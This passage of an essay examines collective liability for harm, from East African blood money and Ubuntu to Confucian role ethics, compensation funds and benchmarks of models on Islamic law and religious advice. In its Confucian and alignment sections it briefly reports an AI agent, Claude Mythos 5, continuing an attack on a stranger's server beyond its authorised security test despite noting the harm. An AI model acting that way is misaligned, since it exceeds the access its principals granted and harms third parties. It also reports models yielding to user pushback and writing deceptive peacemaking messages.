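The outcome depended heavily on which family was stronger. In the Kiangan district, custom set separate fines for the rich, the middle class and the poor. When a rich man wronged a poor one, they usually compromised on the middle fine. But the victim might have to accept the lowest fine if his relatives were in no position to fight, or might win the highest if he seemed fierce enough to kill.

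### Cattle and clans in East Africa

In the Upper Nile region of South Sudan, a killer's relatives must contribute to the compensation (Otim and Diu 2005, *Traditional Authority Study Report for Upper Nile Region*). The cattle-keeping Nuer of the area pay in cattle. According to CSRF, which advises aid agencies in South Sudan, young Nuer men are restrained less by fear of prison than by knowing that their families would have to pay. This claim about their motives is plausible in a community where everyone knows who gave up cows for whom, but testing it would require comparing how often killings occur with and without the practice.

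The same method of payment covers harm caused by animals. After a ram killed someone in Lakes State, its owner pledged five cows to the victim's family, Eye Radio reported. The customary court approved the agreement and fined him one more cow, and the police kept the ram in custody until he paid. Custom there gives an animal that has killed a person to the victim's family, whereas under Exodus it would be stoned.

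Group payment is harder to organise than these examples suggest. Ishida (2017), in *Homicide Compensation in an Îgembe Community in Kenya, 2001–2015*, followed four cases in a farming village in the Kenyan highlands. Îgembe law forbids individuals to settle a killing privately, so one clan must pay another. When the first case arose in 2001, the Athimba clan had not handled one for fifty years and had to learn the procedure from an expert from a distant village. Only one of the four cases reached its final stage. Disagreements within the clan stopped two, and in the fourth the victim's parents preferred to claim what remained of her bride price. Some of the clan's members were children of immigrants from other clans, and Ishida concludes that the clan still had to achieve unity. An industry that waited for a disaster before deciding who belonged to its compensation scheme would probably have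 the same trouble.

State courts have had to decide how to treat these payments. Morris (1974), in *The award of blood money in East African manslaughter cases*, reports that the East African Court of Appeal let criminal courts award blood money as compensation on certain conditions, over one judge's dissent. A judge in Papua New Guinea, quoted in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Legal Pluralism in the Criminal Law*, was more worried about the effect on punishment. He asked whether a court that took a year off a sentence for 1,000 kina and 160 pigs should take off ten years for ten times as much money. Rich offenders would then serve less time than poor ones. A court can avoid this problem by ordering the payment without reducing the sentence.

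Colonial rule also changed what people meant by custom, a point *Customary Law in One Area of 20th Century Africa* (Moore, 2024) makes about the Chagga of Kilimanjaro. This is a good reason not to treat any of these records as describing timeless rules.

### Ubuntu and the radiologist

*Ubuntu* is a southern African ethic based on the idea that people become fully human through their relationships with others. The usual summary is the Zulu saying that a person is a person through other persons. The saying is both a description of how people depend on a community and an instruction to support it.

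In *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, Ferlito, Segers and colleagues (2024) apply this ethic to harm for which it seems unfair to blame any human. They imagine a radiologist who suspects a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than human doctors classifies it as benign. The radiologist trusts the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies.

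The argument begins with the fact that doctors and developers cannot fully foresee or explain what such a system will conclude. Better explanations would help only partly, because most methods for explaining a neural network's output produce hypotheses that may be wrong. Using only transparent models would avoid the problem, but hospitals would lose some of the most accurate systems.

Ferlito and colleagues next ask what responsibility is for. People already hold others responsible for things they cannot fully control, such as parents for damage their children do and senior officials for the work of their departments. They assign responsibility both to identify who caused a harm and deserves blame, and to have someone repair that harm and prevent the next one. A person can have this forward-looking duty without having done anything wrong.

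Ubuntu then gives a reason to share the forward-looking duty. If everyone's welfare depends on the community, everyone with a part in medical AI owes care to the people it affects. This includes developers, companies, politicians, regulators, doctors, patients and ordinary citizens. After the radiologist's error, they should ask why it happened, how to prevent another and how to help the victim, and they should look for support before looking for someone to blame. Before any error occurs, they should involve patients and marginalised groups in decisions about the system. Doctors should also admit how little they understand of it, so that patients can choose whether to rely on it.

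The argument is persuasive about duties before an accident, but it mostly replaces the question of blame without answering it. A hospital that pressed its radiologists to defer to the machine might deserve plenty of blame. The proposal also doesn't specify who must pay or how much, and its list of responsible people includes the patient who died. An 'aqila is cruder, but a widow can at least find out who owes her money and when it is due.

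Ferlito and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a collective can act or intend anything, and that shared responsibility may be a very heavy burden. They present their proposal as inspired by Ubuntu and do not claim to give a systematic account of Ubuntu itself.

### Whether Ubuntu changes anything

One complaint about work of this kind is that the word "Ubuntu" adds little. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a pattern in which writers set out a familiar problem with AI and introduce Ubuntu as a remedy for individualism, without showing what anyone should do differently. The medical proposal is open to this complaint, because Lang and colleagues reach a similar idea without Ubuntu. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes their view that developers, doctors and others should take joint responsibility for the gap.

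A related complaint is that Ubuntu is not a single doctrine. Yilma (2025) argues in *Ethics of AI in Africa* that it offers no clear, coherent and practicable framework for AI, and that African governments and continental bodies rarely mention it in their own AI initiatives. The second point weakens the claim that Ubuntu is Africa's position on AI, though it has little bearing on whether the ethic is sound. Agbenonwossi (2025) replies in *Decolonizing Artificial Intelligence Ethics* that Ubuntu is a structured philosophy and that policymakers have treated it as a cultural ornament. That may be so, but the best reply would be examples in which Ubuntu leads to a different decision.

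Most privacy rules let a person consent to the use of her own data. That data can also affect her relatives and neighbours, so writers who draw on Ubuntu want the community to have a say, as Afrika Techno Policy explains. In medicine, *Beyond the Algorithm* considers a system that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends the standard treatment but ignores her family obligations and whether she can follow the treatment. The system would pass a test of accuracy but might fail one drawn from Ubuntu, because it does not support the relationships on which her care depends.

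The most serious objection is that talk of harmony and shared responsibility can excuse the powerful. If everyone is responsible for an AI system, its maker can escape blame, and a community that prizes reconciliation may press a victim to settle for too little. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, for example, called for "ubuntu but not for victimisation" in the same passage that promised amnesty for political crimes. The family of Steve Biko, an activist who died in police custody, joined a challenge to the amnesty law because it also blocked claims for damages. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1996. The government later paid recognised victims 30,000 rand each, much less than the Truth and Reconciliation Commission had recommended. Defenders of the amnesty answer, perhaps rightly, that it brought out the truth and helped to prevent a civil war, but the victims bore much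 of the burden of reconciliation.

Hierarchy inside the community raises the same worry. Afrika Techno Policy praises work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can marginalise women and that the ethic needs revising with help from African feminism.

The best reply to the charge of excusing the powerful comes from Wodajo and Ebert's *Reimagining Corporate Responsibility for Structural (In)justice in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021). They start from the same communal ethic but argue that each member's duty grows with its power and leverage, whether or not it has done wrong. A large AI company would therefore owe far more than a patient or a small clinic. The victims would decide what counts as an improvement, and the companies would have to help achieve it. Wodajo and Ebert limit this to harms that many actors produce together, such as discrimination by automated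 systems, and keep ordinary liability wherever a victim can prove who did what. They give no formula for measuring leverage, so a legislature would have to supply one.

### A fund paid for by developers

One way to meet this duty is through a compensation fund. Developers would pay into it according to the risk they create, measured, for example, by how many agents they run and what those agents can reach. A victim would have to prove the injury and that an AI system caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. The pedestrian's family could then receive compensation even if nobody could have foreseen the taxi's mistake, whereas the rules on cause may give them nothing in that case.

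A fund could also pay a fixed sum quickly, as under the law of diya. A fixed sum is predictable and saves the family from arguing about what the victim was worth, though it will be too low for some families. Stolen data and ruined reputations would need a separate scale, if the fund should cover them at all.

The main drawback is weaker deterrence. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to compensation, and one of them could prevent 10 million dollars of harm by spending 2 million on better safeguards. This would leave everyone together 8 million better off. But the developer would save only its own tenth of the compensation, or 1 million, so adding the safeguards would leave it 1 million worse off.

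Legislators can reduce this problem by raising a company's contributions after each incident, much as the owner of an ox owes more once the animal is known to gore. They can also let the fund pay the victim first and then recover the money from any company at fault. The classical 'aqila cannot recover from the killer, but it does not cover deliberate killing either. Recovery is probably better for AI, because a large company's carelessness can do far more damage than one person's, and the company can usually afford to pay.

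The Hanafi argument that an offender's backers should have restrained him suggests that people who share liability could also monitor one another. Relatives can do this, but rival companies normally can't see inside each other's laboratories. American nuclear operators get around this problem through inspections. Federal law makes all of them contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island they founded an institute that inspects their plants. AI developers who shared a fund would have a similar reason to demand inspections of one another, although they might also share an interest in keeping embarrassing findings quiet.

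Careful developers could still complain that they are paying for careless ones. A cousin who contributes to blood money can expect his relatives to do the same for him, and developers would get some of that benefit, since the fund would also pay people harmed by their own products. The complaint is stronger from a company whose product can hardly hurt anyone, so makers of spam filters should contribute almost nothing. It would be much stronger still if the group shared punishment as well as payment, because a small levy on an innocent company is a business expense, whereas executing a rebel's sons, as the Tang Code required, was an atrocity.

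Some harm will come from a model whose developer has gone bankrupt, or whose users have altered it so much that nobody can tell where it came from. The other contributors could cover these cases up to a limit. The public treasury, the classical jurists' last resort, could pay the rest, which is fair enough if the public as a whole benefits from the technology and its government has allowed it.

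## Confucian duties of role and the place of a robot in them

A compensation fund pays out only after someone is hurt. Confucian writers were more interested in what people owe each other before then. Confucius said that he could judge lawsuits as well as anyone, but that the real task was to make lawsuits unnecessary (*Analects* 12.13). He also thought that a ruler who relies on punishments teaches people to dodge them without shame, while one who relies on virtue and ritual gives them a sense of shame, so they correct themselves (2.3).

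### Ritual, names and remonstrance

The Chinese word for ritual, *li*, originally referred to sacrifices. Confucians extended it to mourning, court ceremony, gifts and greetings, and eventually to all proper conduct between people. A handshake is a small modern example, because each person shows respect for the other by doing his part at the right moment. The conduct *li* requires depends on the relationship between the people involved. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) lists five model relationships from the classics: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. The paper follows a modern school of interpreters who call Confucianism a role-based ethic, in which a person's duties come mostly from being a parent, a teacher or a friend.

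Confucius wanted people to live up to the names of their roles. When a disciple asked what he would do first in government, he said he would correct names (13.3). He told a duke that good government meant the ruler being a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son (12.11). Mencius drew the radical conclusion that the last Shang king, a tyrant, had forfeited the name of king. When a later king asked him whether a minister may kill his ruler, as the rebels who overthrew the Shang king had done, Mencius replied that he had heard of the execution of a mere fellow, but not of the murder of a ruler (1B:8).

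The same test applies to job titles in AI. A penetration tester attacks computer systems with their owners' permission, so an agent that breaks into a stranger's system is no longer a tester, even if that title appears in its instructions. Similarly, a company's "safety team" doesn't deserve its name if it has no power to delay a release.

Subordinates also have a duty to remonstrate, which means telling a superior that he is doing wrong. When a disciple asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him not to deceive the ruler but to oppose him openly (14.22). Children should object to their parents' faults more gently and stay respectful if the parents ignore them (4.18). Mencius said a minister's duty depends on his position (5B:9). Ministers from the ruler's own family should remonstrate about serious faults and replace him if he keeps ignoring them, while other ministers should remonstrate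 and then leave. In a modern company, directors can dismiss a chief executive, but an engineer can only object and resign. Confucius blamed the officials in the story of the escaped tiger because they stayed in office and let the war go ahead.

### The arrow-maker and the armourer

In 2A:7, Mencius also warns people to choose their trade, and so their role, with care. He says an arrow-maker is no less humane than an armourer, yet the arrow-maker worries that his arrows will fail to wound people, while the armourer worries that people will be wounded. He sees the same difference between a coffin-maker and a healer. A decent man can acquire a stake in harm simply through his work, just as a coffin-maker who has hurt nobody does better business when people die.

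AI developers often do the work of both the arrow-maker and the armourer in Mencius. A model that can find security holes can help a software company close them or help a thief get through them. What the developers worry about depends partly on how they measure success. If they score a model by how many targets it breaks into, they worry, like the arrow-maker, that it will fail to do harm, whereas if they score it by how many holes it repairs, they worry, like the armourer, that people will be harmed. A firm that sells protection against AI attacks resembles Mencius's coffin-maker, since new break-ins bring it customers.

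Mencius's advice about making arrows applies at a different time from the rules on liability. He does not tell anyone to stop making them or require the arrow-maker to pay for the deaths they cause. A duty of role begins when a person takes the job, whereas a judge deciding liability starts with an injury and works back to whoever caused it or had custody of the thing that did. An engineer who keeps quiet about a flaw in a driverless taxi has failed in his role even if the taxi never hits anyone. If he objects in time and the company ignores him, he has done his duty even if a pedestrian dies, although the company may still owe her family money.

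The weakness of such a duty is that there may be nobody who can enforce it. Before an accident there is no victim to complain, and the engineer's employer may prefer him to keep quiet.

### Role obligations and no rights

Most Confucian proposals about AI give a role to the machine as well as to its makers. The business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler would assign robots role obligations but no rights, because they think rights set people against each other. A husband who refuses to wash the dishes because he has a right not to, for example, treats his wife like a stranger. Robots usually work alongside people, so Kim and Strudler prefer to think of both as members of a team. *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (Seok 2024) cites their work with approval.

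One Confucian account of how to treat robots borrows a comparison with basketball. If a guard fails to pass to an open teammate, she has played badly, and anyone on the team can tell her so without claiming that the teammate had a right to the ball. Similarly, if an engineer recklessly damages Atlas, a humanoid robot that might one day do rescue work, she has failed in her duty to the project. We can blame her without supposing that Atlas had a right to safety.

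Robots could also hold authority, because Confucian authority depends on merit. Software that directs warehouse workers could deserve obedience if it is competent and committed to the good of everyone there, including the workers. The workers must be able to object, and robots under human authority should be able to object too.

The proposal deals well with people who mistreat robots, but it is less helpful when a robot injures a person. Unlike a temple deity in India, which has property and hardly any duties, the robot would own nothing and could not pay for a breach of its duties. In practice, its obligations would be instructions to the people who build and run it. The basketball comparison also fits injuries poorly, because the guard's teammates all have the same standing to complain, while the family of a dead pedestrian has a claim that bystanders do not share. Kim and Strudler accept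 that their model suits families and teams and that elsewhere people should fall back on individual rights. That would apply to the pedestrian in the taxi case and the stranger in the break-in case, since neither is on the robot's team.

### Robots that rebuke people

Zhu and colleagues give the robot the role of a friend or teammate. In the *Analects*, good friends are demanding and speak up when one of them does wrong. A robot that politely goes along with a wicked request is therefore a bad friend. Zhu and colleagues want the robot to answer with a rebuke that openly blames the person who asked, even though this is impolite.

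Their case begins with earlier experiments by members of the same group. Participants read about or watched someone telling a robot to "destroy the computer" in a room with two computers. The robot asked whether the person meant the left one or the right one. Afterwards, participants were more likely to think that the robot considered the act permissible and would carry it out, and more inclined to think it permissible themselves. Merely asking for clarification had implied that destroying a computer was fine. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, a 2020 paper on this problem, tested software that considers the morality of a command before asking what it means. Participants found the new reply more appropriate, and it at least avoided weakening the norm.

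The Confucian part of the argument concerns when and why to rebuke. Confucius thought it pointless to criticize what is already past (3.21), and the seventeenth-century philosopher Wang Fuzhi held that a slightly selfish desire recedes if blame follows at once. The robot should therefore speak when it hears the request, before the deed. It should blame people only if this is likely to make them reflect. Mencius thought that everyone is born with a "heart of shame", which can grow into the virtue of righteousness. Zhu and colleagues hope that rebukes will exercise this sense of shame until people learn to blame themselves and no longer need the robot.

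Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) also argue, in *Tact in Noncompliance*, that the harshness of a robot's refusal should match the seriousness of the request. Zhu and colleagues report that people liked robots better when the two matched. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied commands that a robot had both moral and physical reasons to refuse, such as throwing a cup of hot coffee at someone. They concluded from participants' preferred replies that the robot should always include the moral reason. A robot that mentions only a physical reason, such as a weak arm, implies that it would obey if it were able to.

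It is less clear that appeals to a person's role improve behaviour. In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, Wen, Kim and colleagues recruited 367 American crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and kept the data of 316. Each participant counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in a passage from an 1847 book about trades, then in a second passage. Between the two counts, a small humanoid robot on video thanked everyone, told one group that they were obliged to provide good data if they accepted payment, and told another that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing good data. The study had four versions, which differed in when participants answered a survey about their attitudes to doing paid work well.

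| Version | Participants | Survey before the first task | After the robot's message | Effect of the role message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Yes | Survey, then second task | None found |
| 2 | 48 | Yes | Second task, then survey | Better attitude to careful work |
| 3 | 108 | No | Second task, then survey | None found |
| 4 | 105 | No | Survey, then second task | Fewer errors |

The fourth version gave fairly strong evidence of an effect, since the data were about 15 times more likely if the type of message mattered than if it did not. Wen and colleagues suggest that the survey made people reflect on their role before they acted on it, which is how Confucians think moral growth works. But the survey also repeated the role message's wording about being paid to do a job, so it may only have reinforced the reminder. Only two of the sixteen main comparisons across the four versions favoured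 an effect, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that some findings could be false positives. They also worry that companies could use such robots to push employees into overwork.

In *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*, Boyoung Kim, Wen and colleagues gave online participants a chance to cheat in a die-rolling game. Some first heard that cheating is wrong, others that it would make them cheaters, and others that a good member of their online community would not do it. The appeal to the community reduced cheating when a human delivered it, but none of the advice worked when a robot gave it. In three further studies by Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024), a robot's advice again failed to deter cheating. The group had more success when a robot asked university students to donate lottery tickets to a student charity event. There, an appeal to the students' role brought in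 more than an appeal to duty.

Together, the experiments give designers a good reason to stop robots from seeming to approve of wrongdoing, but much less reason to expect a robot to improve anyone's character. Whether rebukes develop a sense of shame is a question Zhu and colleagues left to later research, and an experiment on counting words could not answer it.

### Liu's rules from the *Analects*

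The philosopher JeeLoo Liu writes rules for the robot's own conduct. Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, admits that turning an ethic of character into rules takes a liberal reading of the *Analects*. In short form, the rules require a robot to:

1. fulfil its assigned role first and foremost
2. avoid imposing on people what they would least want, when it has other options
3. speak and act in a trustworthy way
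4. judge each situation flexibly and do what suits it best
5. be humble in speech and manner
6. respect its task and the person it is dealing with
7. help people to improve morally, unless this breaks the first or second rule, and refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in them.

The first rule comes from the virtue of loyalty, which Liu understands as loyalty to a role and its moral duties rather than obedience to a person. Confucius taught that someone who does not hold an office should not meddle in its business. Liu thinks this is especially wise for powerful machines, since a nursing robot should not start deciding whether a patient's life is worth saving. The second rule comes from the saying "Do not impose on others what you would not wish for yourself". A robot may have no wishes, so Liu would have programmers give it a ranking of human preferences. Liu leaves out filial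 piety, children's devotion to their parents, because a robot specially devoted to its designers could be dangerous.

Liu tests the rules on a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A robot that drives the trolley or supervises the railway should divert it, because preventing deaths is part of its job. A robot that happens to be passing should do nothing. Neither robot should push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

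Liu also says that a driverless car should not sacrifice its driver to save a school bus or several pedestrians, since its role is to keep the driver safe. Nevins reached a similar conclusion from a rabbi's ruling about a traveller's water. But a good human driver also owes care to people on the pavement, and a chauffeur should not swerve into a crowd to protect a passenger. Liu's answer depends on a narrow definition of the car's role, and the manufacturer would probably be the one to define it.

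The break-in case raises a similar difficulty. A model that puts its assigned role "first and foremost" might continue an attack, as Claude Mythos 5 did. Liu could reply that attacking strangers is not part of a tester's role, and that the second and seventh rules forbid it anyway. This is a good reply, but it depends on the older idea that names carry moral standards, without which the first rule protects whoever writes the job description.

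### Whether a vessel can hold a role

Many Confucian scholars doubt that a machine can hold a role. In *Analects* 2.12, Confucius says that a gentleman, a person of noble character, is not a vessel, which has only one use. A gentleman can judge what any situation requires. Seok explains that "Confucian AI" therefore sounds contradictory to these scholars. The philosopher Sor-hoon Tan adds that AI lacks real relationships with people, which Confucians think are necessary for virtue.

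Seok answers that developers could train a system to recognise the duties of a particular role and to develop suitable dispositions by dealing with particular users, instead of giving it a fixed list of rules. Seok thinks chatbots mostly treat their users as interchangeable. Such training would make a system more attentive, but a skilled waiter can be attentive without caring about anyone. Confucius called the village worthy who looks good to everybody but has no inner commitment to virtue a thief of virtue (17.13).

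Kim and Strudler reply that the village worthy's fault is hypocrisy, and that a robot need not pretend to have feelings. Their more general argument that future robots could take part in ritual draws partly on functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. For readers who reject that view, they point out that Japanese people treat some mountains as sacred without thinking them conscious. This example shows that people can have duties towards a thing without a mind, but not that such a thing can have duties of its own.

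Shame matters here because, in Confucius's account, people who have it correct themselves when no official is watching. A system without shame may still behave well, but someone has to keep checking it. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes mentioned the harm it might do and carried on, which is roughly how a person without shame behaves. Other systems may do better. An apology from any system is weak evidence of shame, because developers can train a model to apologise.

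Another passage in the *Analects* suggests a more modest place for the machine. When the disciple Zigong asked what Confucius thought of him, Confucius called him a vessel, then specified a precious one used in sacrifices (5.4). Such a vessel has an honourable place in the rite, and the participants must handle it properly, but they would not blame it if the rite went wrong. An AI system could have a role in this limited sense, with a defined job and standards for doing it. The people who assigned the job would still need the capacity for shame and would answer for the result.

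### Rank, strangers and payment

Critics of role ethics worry most about hierarchy. *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2021) discusses the philosopher Higgins's concern that strong pressure to conform to family roles can oppress sexual minorities and others who live those roles differently. Another critic, Bell, argues that roles need outside moral standards because their duties change over time and sometimes conflict. Ni, who defends role ethics, replies that people work out their duties in their dealings with each other, rather than having them fixed in advance by a role.

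Ni's reply is reasonable for a family but of little use to an engineer who must write the software first. Zhu, Williams and Wen suggest giving a household robot some general duties and letting it learn the rest from the person it lives with. They concede that the robot would need more basic principles when duties conflict, such as when a patient refuses medicine. They also replace the five classical relationships, some of which they consider sexist, with pairs such as supervisor and subordinate, adept and novice, and owner and owned. Wen, Han and Williams (2022) have since built a system that combines such roles with ordinary moral rules.

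The best Confucian answer to concerns about hierarchy is remonstrance, the duty to object to a superior's conduct, along with Mencius's view that a tyrant is no king. But this duty protects people only if superiors listen or subordinates can safely leave. Zhu and colleagues accept that a son's rebuke of his father may not work because of the difference in power. A robot that its owner can switch off is in an even weaker position than the son.

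Strangers are a harder problem, since none of the five relationships covers them. Zhu and colleagues answer with "care with distinction", the idea that people owe most to those closest to them and less, but still something, to everyone else. Mencius gives this some support when he says that anyone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm, and not because he hopes to win favour with the parents (2A:6). This is enough to condemn a taxi company that neglects pedestrians' safety, but it does not settle how much weight a car should give pedestrians when its passenger is also in danger.

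Loyalty to one's own people can also harm strangers. A governor once boasted to Confucius of a man so upright that he testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that where he came from, upright fathers and sons covered up for each other (13.18). We don't learn from the passage whether the owner got the sheep back. Some modern defenders argue that the son should privately persuade his father to return it, which would be good, but the father might refuse. An employee or an AI agent that covered up for a company in this way would leave victims without the evidence they need.

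Confucian ethics has no rule on who pays, and its defenders can fairly say that it never needed one, because imperial China had a legal code for that. It still makes sense to divide the work between ethics and law. A taxi company's engineers can use Confucian duties to judge when to speak up, and a court can treat their ignored warnings as evidence of fault, but the law has to set the amount owed to the pedestrian's family.

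### Confucian language in Chinese AI policy

Chinese officials use some of this vocabulary. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) finds clear references to Chinese philosophy in several official documents on AI ethics. A 2019 report on ethical risks says AI should aim at *shan*, or goodness, which Di Toro takes as an allusion to Mencius. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a national committee of specialists issued in 2021, call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness" and for self-reflection and self-discipline at every stage of an AI system's life. A 2022 position paper from the foreign ministry promotes a "people-centered" approach and "AI for good".

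Most of these passages would assign the same duties if their Confucian words were deleted, which suggests that the words are decoration rather than borrowed ideas. The 2021 norms set six basic requirements, which cover human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability and education in ethics. EU or UNESCO officials could have written nearly the same list. The norms also call humans "the ultimately responsible entities", a view shared by most of the Muslim jurists and rabbis who have written about AI.

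The demand for self-reflection is more plausibly Confucian. In *Analects* 4.17, Confucius advises anyone who meets a bad person to look inward for the same faults. The norms apply this advice to people who work on AI, before any harm occurs, much as Mencius wanted people to think before taking up a trade. But Di Toro classes these documents as soft law, meaning they state values and principles without the force of regulations, so a developer who skips the self-reflection need not expect a penalty.

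"Harmony" is the most ambiguous of the borrowed words. In *Analects* 13.23, the gentleman is in harmony with others without conforming to them, and Di Toro cites the philosopher Li Chenyang's view that harmony involves tension and difference. Harmony is also a political slogan. President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, and Chinese internet users soon began to joke that censors had "harmonised" deleted posts. None of the six requirements mentions remonstrance, the part of the tradition that would protect an engineer who reports that her employer's model is dangerous.

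## Religious and customary norms as targets for AI behaviour

A call for "harmony" in a policy document can affect how an AI system behaves only after developers turn the word into an alignment target, meaning the values, rules or wishes that they train the system to follow. Developers can train a model to imitate many examples of good answers, or have people compare answers and train the model towards the kind they prefer. They can also write down a set of principles, have the model criticise and revise its own answers against them, and train it on the results.

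Anthropic relies heavily on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and behaviour the company wants from its models. The document, which has about 29,000 words according to Business Report (2026), replaced a simple list of rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes the aim as teaching the chatbot how to think, not just what to do. Religious norms could enter training by any of these routes, but ratings probably suit them worst, because people tend to reward answers they like and a rabbi or an imam sometimes has to give an answer the questioner dislikes.

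### Rulings, reasoning and the duties of a trustee

Suppose an AI agent is testing a company's security, with the company's permission, and comes across an unlocked server that belongs to a stranger. A tradition could offer the agent three kinds of guidance:

- **A ruling.** Fiqh and halakhah both generally forbid using someone else's property without permission.
- **A way of reasoning.** The agent could look for a settled case with the same rationale and report where authorities disagree. The Mishnah preserves opinions that lost the argument, partly so that a later court can rely on them.
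- **An account of what a servant or trustee owes.** A trustee who holds keys for one purpose may not use them for another, even if nobody has listed the doors he must leave shut.

The trustee's duty is especially useful here because it covers gaps in the instructions, such as the one in Anthropic's faulty security tests, where nobody had told the models which machines were out of bounds.

Some developers have taken a cruder approach by reducing a tradition to a few values. *PICACO* (2025), a method for steering a model through its prompt, represents Confucianism with an instruction to reflect "Benevolence, Conformity, Tradition, and Security". This version leaves out remonstrance and adds conformity, which Confucius contrasted with harmony. *C-VARC* (2025) is far more detailed, with 257,609 rules of thumb for Chinese models. It organises them under China's twelve core socialist values, so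 it reflects the modern state's priorities more than Confucian ethics.

Written principles can change a model's answers, though unevenly. *MedConstBench* (2026) compared ten models' answers to medical ethics questions under four constitutions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed most, while scores for doing the patient good hardly changed because they were already near the top of the scale. A religious constitution might likewise make little difference where a model already follows the tradition's norms.

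### What models know about Islamic law

A model must know a ruling correctly before it can apply it. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions about 38 legal works, which span seven Sunni and Shia schools and about 1,200 years. An expert in Islamic law extracted the source material by hand. The tasks ranged from naming a book's author to applying an old rule to a new case by analogy. Another model marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with those of two human experts on a sample of 140.

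GPT-5 did best, answering 68% of questions correctly when the prompt included worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, answered 31% correctly. Elmahjub and colleagues also report "hallucination" rates of 21% for GPT-5 and 57% for Llama. These figures overstate how often the models invented rulings or sources, because the scoring counts every wrong answer as a hallucination.

The models were better at general principles than at exact rules. Without worked examples, GPT-5 correctly explained the reason behind a ruling 83% of the time, but correctly listed a ruling's conditions only 44% of the time. Lawyers need the conditions, since a contract that fails to meet one may be void. One question contained the false premise that the jurist Abu Hanifa set eight conditions for a sale with payment in advance and delivery later. He set six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Out of 51 questions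 with false premises, GPT-OSS-120B accepted the premise in 44, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted it in four. No model declined to answer more than 4% of the questions overall.

The overall scores are less precise than they look because they give thirteen tasks equal weight, although one task has 267 questions and another has five. GPT-5 gained about two percentage points from the worked examples, but two extra correct answers in the five-question task account for more than the whole gain. That task asked models to compare schools, so the test provides very little evidence on whether models can record disagreement properly.

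Other models have done better on a different test. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship for *IslamicTurathBench* and gave 148 of them to a panel of Islamic Studies experts. On that subset, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 and the panel 0.75. The gap nearly disappeared on open questions with no passage to consult, where the model scored 0.77 and the panel 0.75. The panelists were generalists, so a specialist might have beaten the model in their own field. Even so, the claim by Elmahjub and colleagues that models lack adequate knowledge of Islamic law looks out of date.

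Accuracy does not settle which school a model should follow. In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 800 questions in which each of the four answers was correct for a different Sunni school. Gemini 3 Flash chose among the schools almost evenly, whereas GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. By the paper's statistical test, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a significant preference. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's result, since it gave about 285 Hanbali answers and chance would give 200. A Maliki user unaware of such a preference could accidentally follow another school's rule.

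### Advice to believers

A model can state a norm correctly and still advise people to break it. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested this with 140 dilemmas based on a thirteenth-century collection of Quranic verses and sayings of the Prophet. In one, a worker whose colleague steals credit is tempted to backbite by telling the team what she is really like. After the model's first answer, the user pushes back once, for example by insisting that everyone says it's fine. Two other models then score the advice from −1, for endorsing the wrongdoing, to +1, for advice in the Prophet's manner.

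Kadous and Olsen ran each dilemma three ways: without mentioning the user's religion, with a line stating that the user was a practising Muslim, and with both that line and a one-page guide to good companionship. The table shows how five of the eight systems scored after the user pushed back.

| System | Faith unstated | Faith stated | With the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, an Islamic assistant built on Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.66 |
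| GPT-5.5 | +0.28 | +0.73 | +0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.65 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.48 | −0.13 | +0.12 |

Most of the general models gave advice suited to a Muslim only when it was clear that the user was one. All eight systems gave worse advice after users pushed back, especially when users insisted or made a personal appeal. Adding one instruction to hold firm raised Ansari's score from +0.48 to +0.84.

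The scores depend on who decides what the tradition requires. In one dilemma, a user wants to reconcile two brothers by falsely telling each that the other had said affectionate things about him. Ansari cited a saying of the Prophet that excuses untruths told to make peace, and wrote the messages. Kadous and Olsen treat this as a misuse of a genuine text and gave the response the lowest score. But one well-known version of the saying excuses a peacemaker who invents good information, so some jurists might side with Ansari.

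*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, including Judaism, Buddhism, Taoism and a secular one for comparison. Across the five models tested, the gap between the best-served and worst-served tradition was 0.55 when the prompt did not state the user's faith, 0.31 when it did, and 0.23 with a guide.

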